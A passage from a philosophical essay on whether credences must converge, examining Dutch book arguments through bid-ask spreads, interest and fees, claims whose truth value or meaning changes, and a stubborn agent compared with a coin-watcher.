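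An agent may also have different prices for buying and selling a bet. Hájek describes a way to represent imprecise credences in which the agent's highest buying price is lower than her lowest selling price. Suppose she will buy a bet at 30 cents and sell it at 50 on odd days, and buy at 45 and sell at 65 on even days. Both prices rise and fall by 15 cents forever, but a bookie who buys the bet from her at 50 cents can sell it back for only 45, so he loses 5 cents.

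The bookie can profit without end at fixed levels only if the agent's buying price keeps rising above a selling price that she keeps returning to. The argument therefore requires only that some number, such as 0.48 in this example, eventually stays inside her price range or as close to it as you like. Her prices don't have to settle. At the extreme, as Hájek points out, an agent who would pay nothing for a share and sell one only for a full dollar is safe from every bookie, because her prices reveal nothing about what she believes.

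Waiting also costs the bookie money. If he borrows his 40 cents at 5% interest a year, he owes 60 cents after about 8.3 years, so he earns nothing if the rise takes longer than that. An agent whose swings took longer and longer would eventually be safe from him. Even if he completes one cycle a year forever and makes 20 cents each time, those profits are worth only $4 today to someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

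We can remove this cost by having each share pay a bank deposit instead of a dollar. The deposit is opened on day 1 with one dollar and left to collect interest. The bookie borrows 0.40 of a deposit to buy a share and later sells the share for 0.60 of a deposit. In dollars, his debt and the share's price grow at the same rate, so he keeps 0.20 of a deposit however long he waits. If people discount the future at the bank's interest rate, the profit from each cycle is always worth 20 cents today, so endless cycles are again worth more than any given sum.

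No similar device removes a fee on each share. A defender of exact convergence can reply that fees are part of the market, not of the agent's beliefs, so we should set them to zero when judging those beliefs. That seems right if the profit is only a sign of a fault in her credences. But if she should settle in order to protect her money, her credences need to settle only to within the fee.

### Sentences that change their truth value

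The requirement covers only a fixed proposition, and "it is raining now" expresses a different proposition each day. On a dry Monday, an agent has credence 0.05 in the sentence, and the bookie buys a share from her for 5 cents. On Tuesday it pours, and her credence in the same sentence is 0.95. But the bookie's share is a bet on Monday's weather, so she won't pay 95 cents for it and he can't complete the cycle.

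Mathematical claims don't change their truth value, but a sequence of different claims can still produce credences that never settle. In the sequence "1 is even", "2 is even", "3 is even" and so on, an agent who can tell odd numbers from even ones has credence 0 in the first claim, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, and she would be wrong to let her credences converge.

Ordinary disputes are often less clear. Someone whose credence in "the economy is healthy" goes up and down for decades may be responding to changes in the economy, or she may keep changing her mind about the same facts. To find out which, we have to put a date on the claim. If her credence that the economy was healthy in 1995 also swings forever, the argument applies to her.

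The meaning of a word can change too. In 2006, astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet", and many people became much less confident that Pluto is one. A bookie who had bought a share in "Pluto is not a planet" the year before would have had to argue about which definition the share used. The requirement therefore applies only to claims with a fixed date and a fixed meaning, but this is no reason to reject it for those claims.

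### The agent who never changes her mind

The easiest way to have a credence that converges is never to change it. Suppose someone has credence 0.95 that the earth is flat and ignores all evidence to the contrary. She will always buy or sell a share for 95 cents, so a bookie can't make money from her by buying low and selling high.

The coin allows a more exact comparison, with a stubborn woman who watches the same fair coin as the coin-watcher but is certain that it lands heads with probability 2/3. No run of tails will change her mind. Her credence in that bias has converged to 1, while the coin-watcher's credence never settles. Yet if exactly half of the first 10,000 flips are heads, the two women's forecasts receive the same penalty in bits, so convergence has not made the stubborn woman's forecasts any better.

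The stubborn woman is also easy to exploit in other ways. A bettor who sells her a share in heads before each flip receives 66.7 cents and pays out a dollar half the time, so he makes an average of 16.7 cents per flip, or about $1,667 over 10,000 flips. The buy-low, sell-high bookie makes an average of $6.57 from the coin-watcher over the same number of flips. The bettor on single flips could make nearly as much from the coin-watcher as from the stubborn woman, by selling her heads when she favors heads and tails when she favors tails. Most of what is wrong with the coin-watcher's credences therefore doesn't show up in their oscillation.

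Logical induction rules out many stubborn agents, because its traders can exploit an agent who keeps a price of 95 cents on a refuted sentence. But the traders need a refutation, or at least other claims whose prices don't fit with her price for the sentence. If nobody can ever settle φ, and her other credences fit with her credence in φ, she can keep it at 0.95 forever and no trader can exploit her.

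The coin-watcher could meet the requirement by becoming stubborn herself. If she ignored every flip after the thousandth and kept the credence she had then, the bookie's profits would soon end. But if the coin did favor heads, she might never find out.

Hájek warns that a successful Dutch book argument shows at most that an agent is irrational in one respect. The agent may be doing as well as possible in every other respect, and there may even be nothing better she could do overall. The bookie can profit from the coin-watcher, who has too few hypotheses, but not from the stubborn woman, even though only the coin-watcher responds to the flips.
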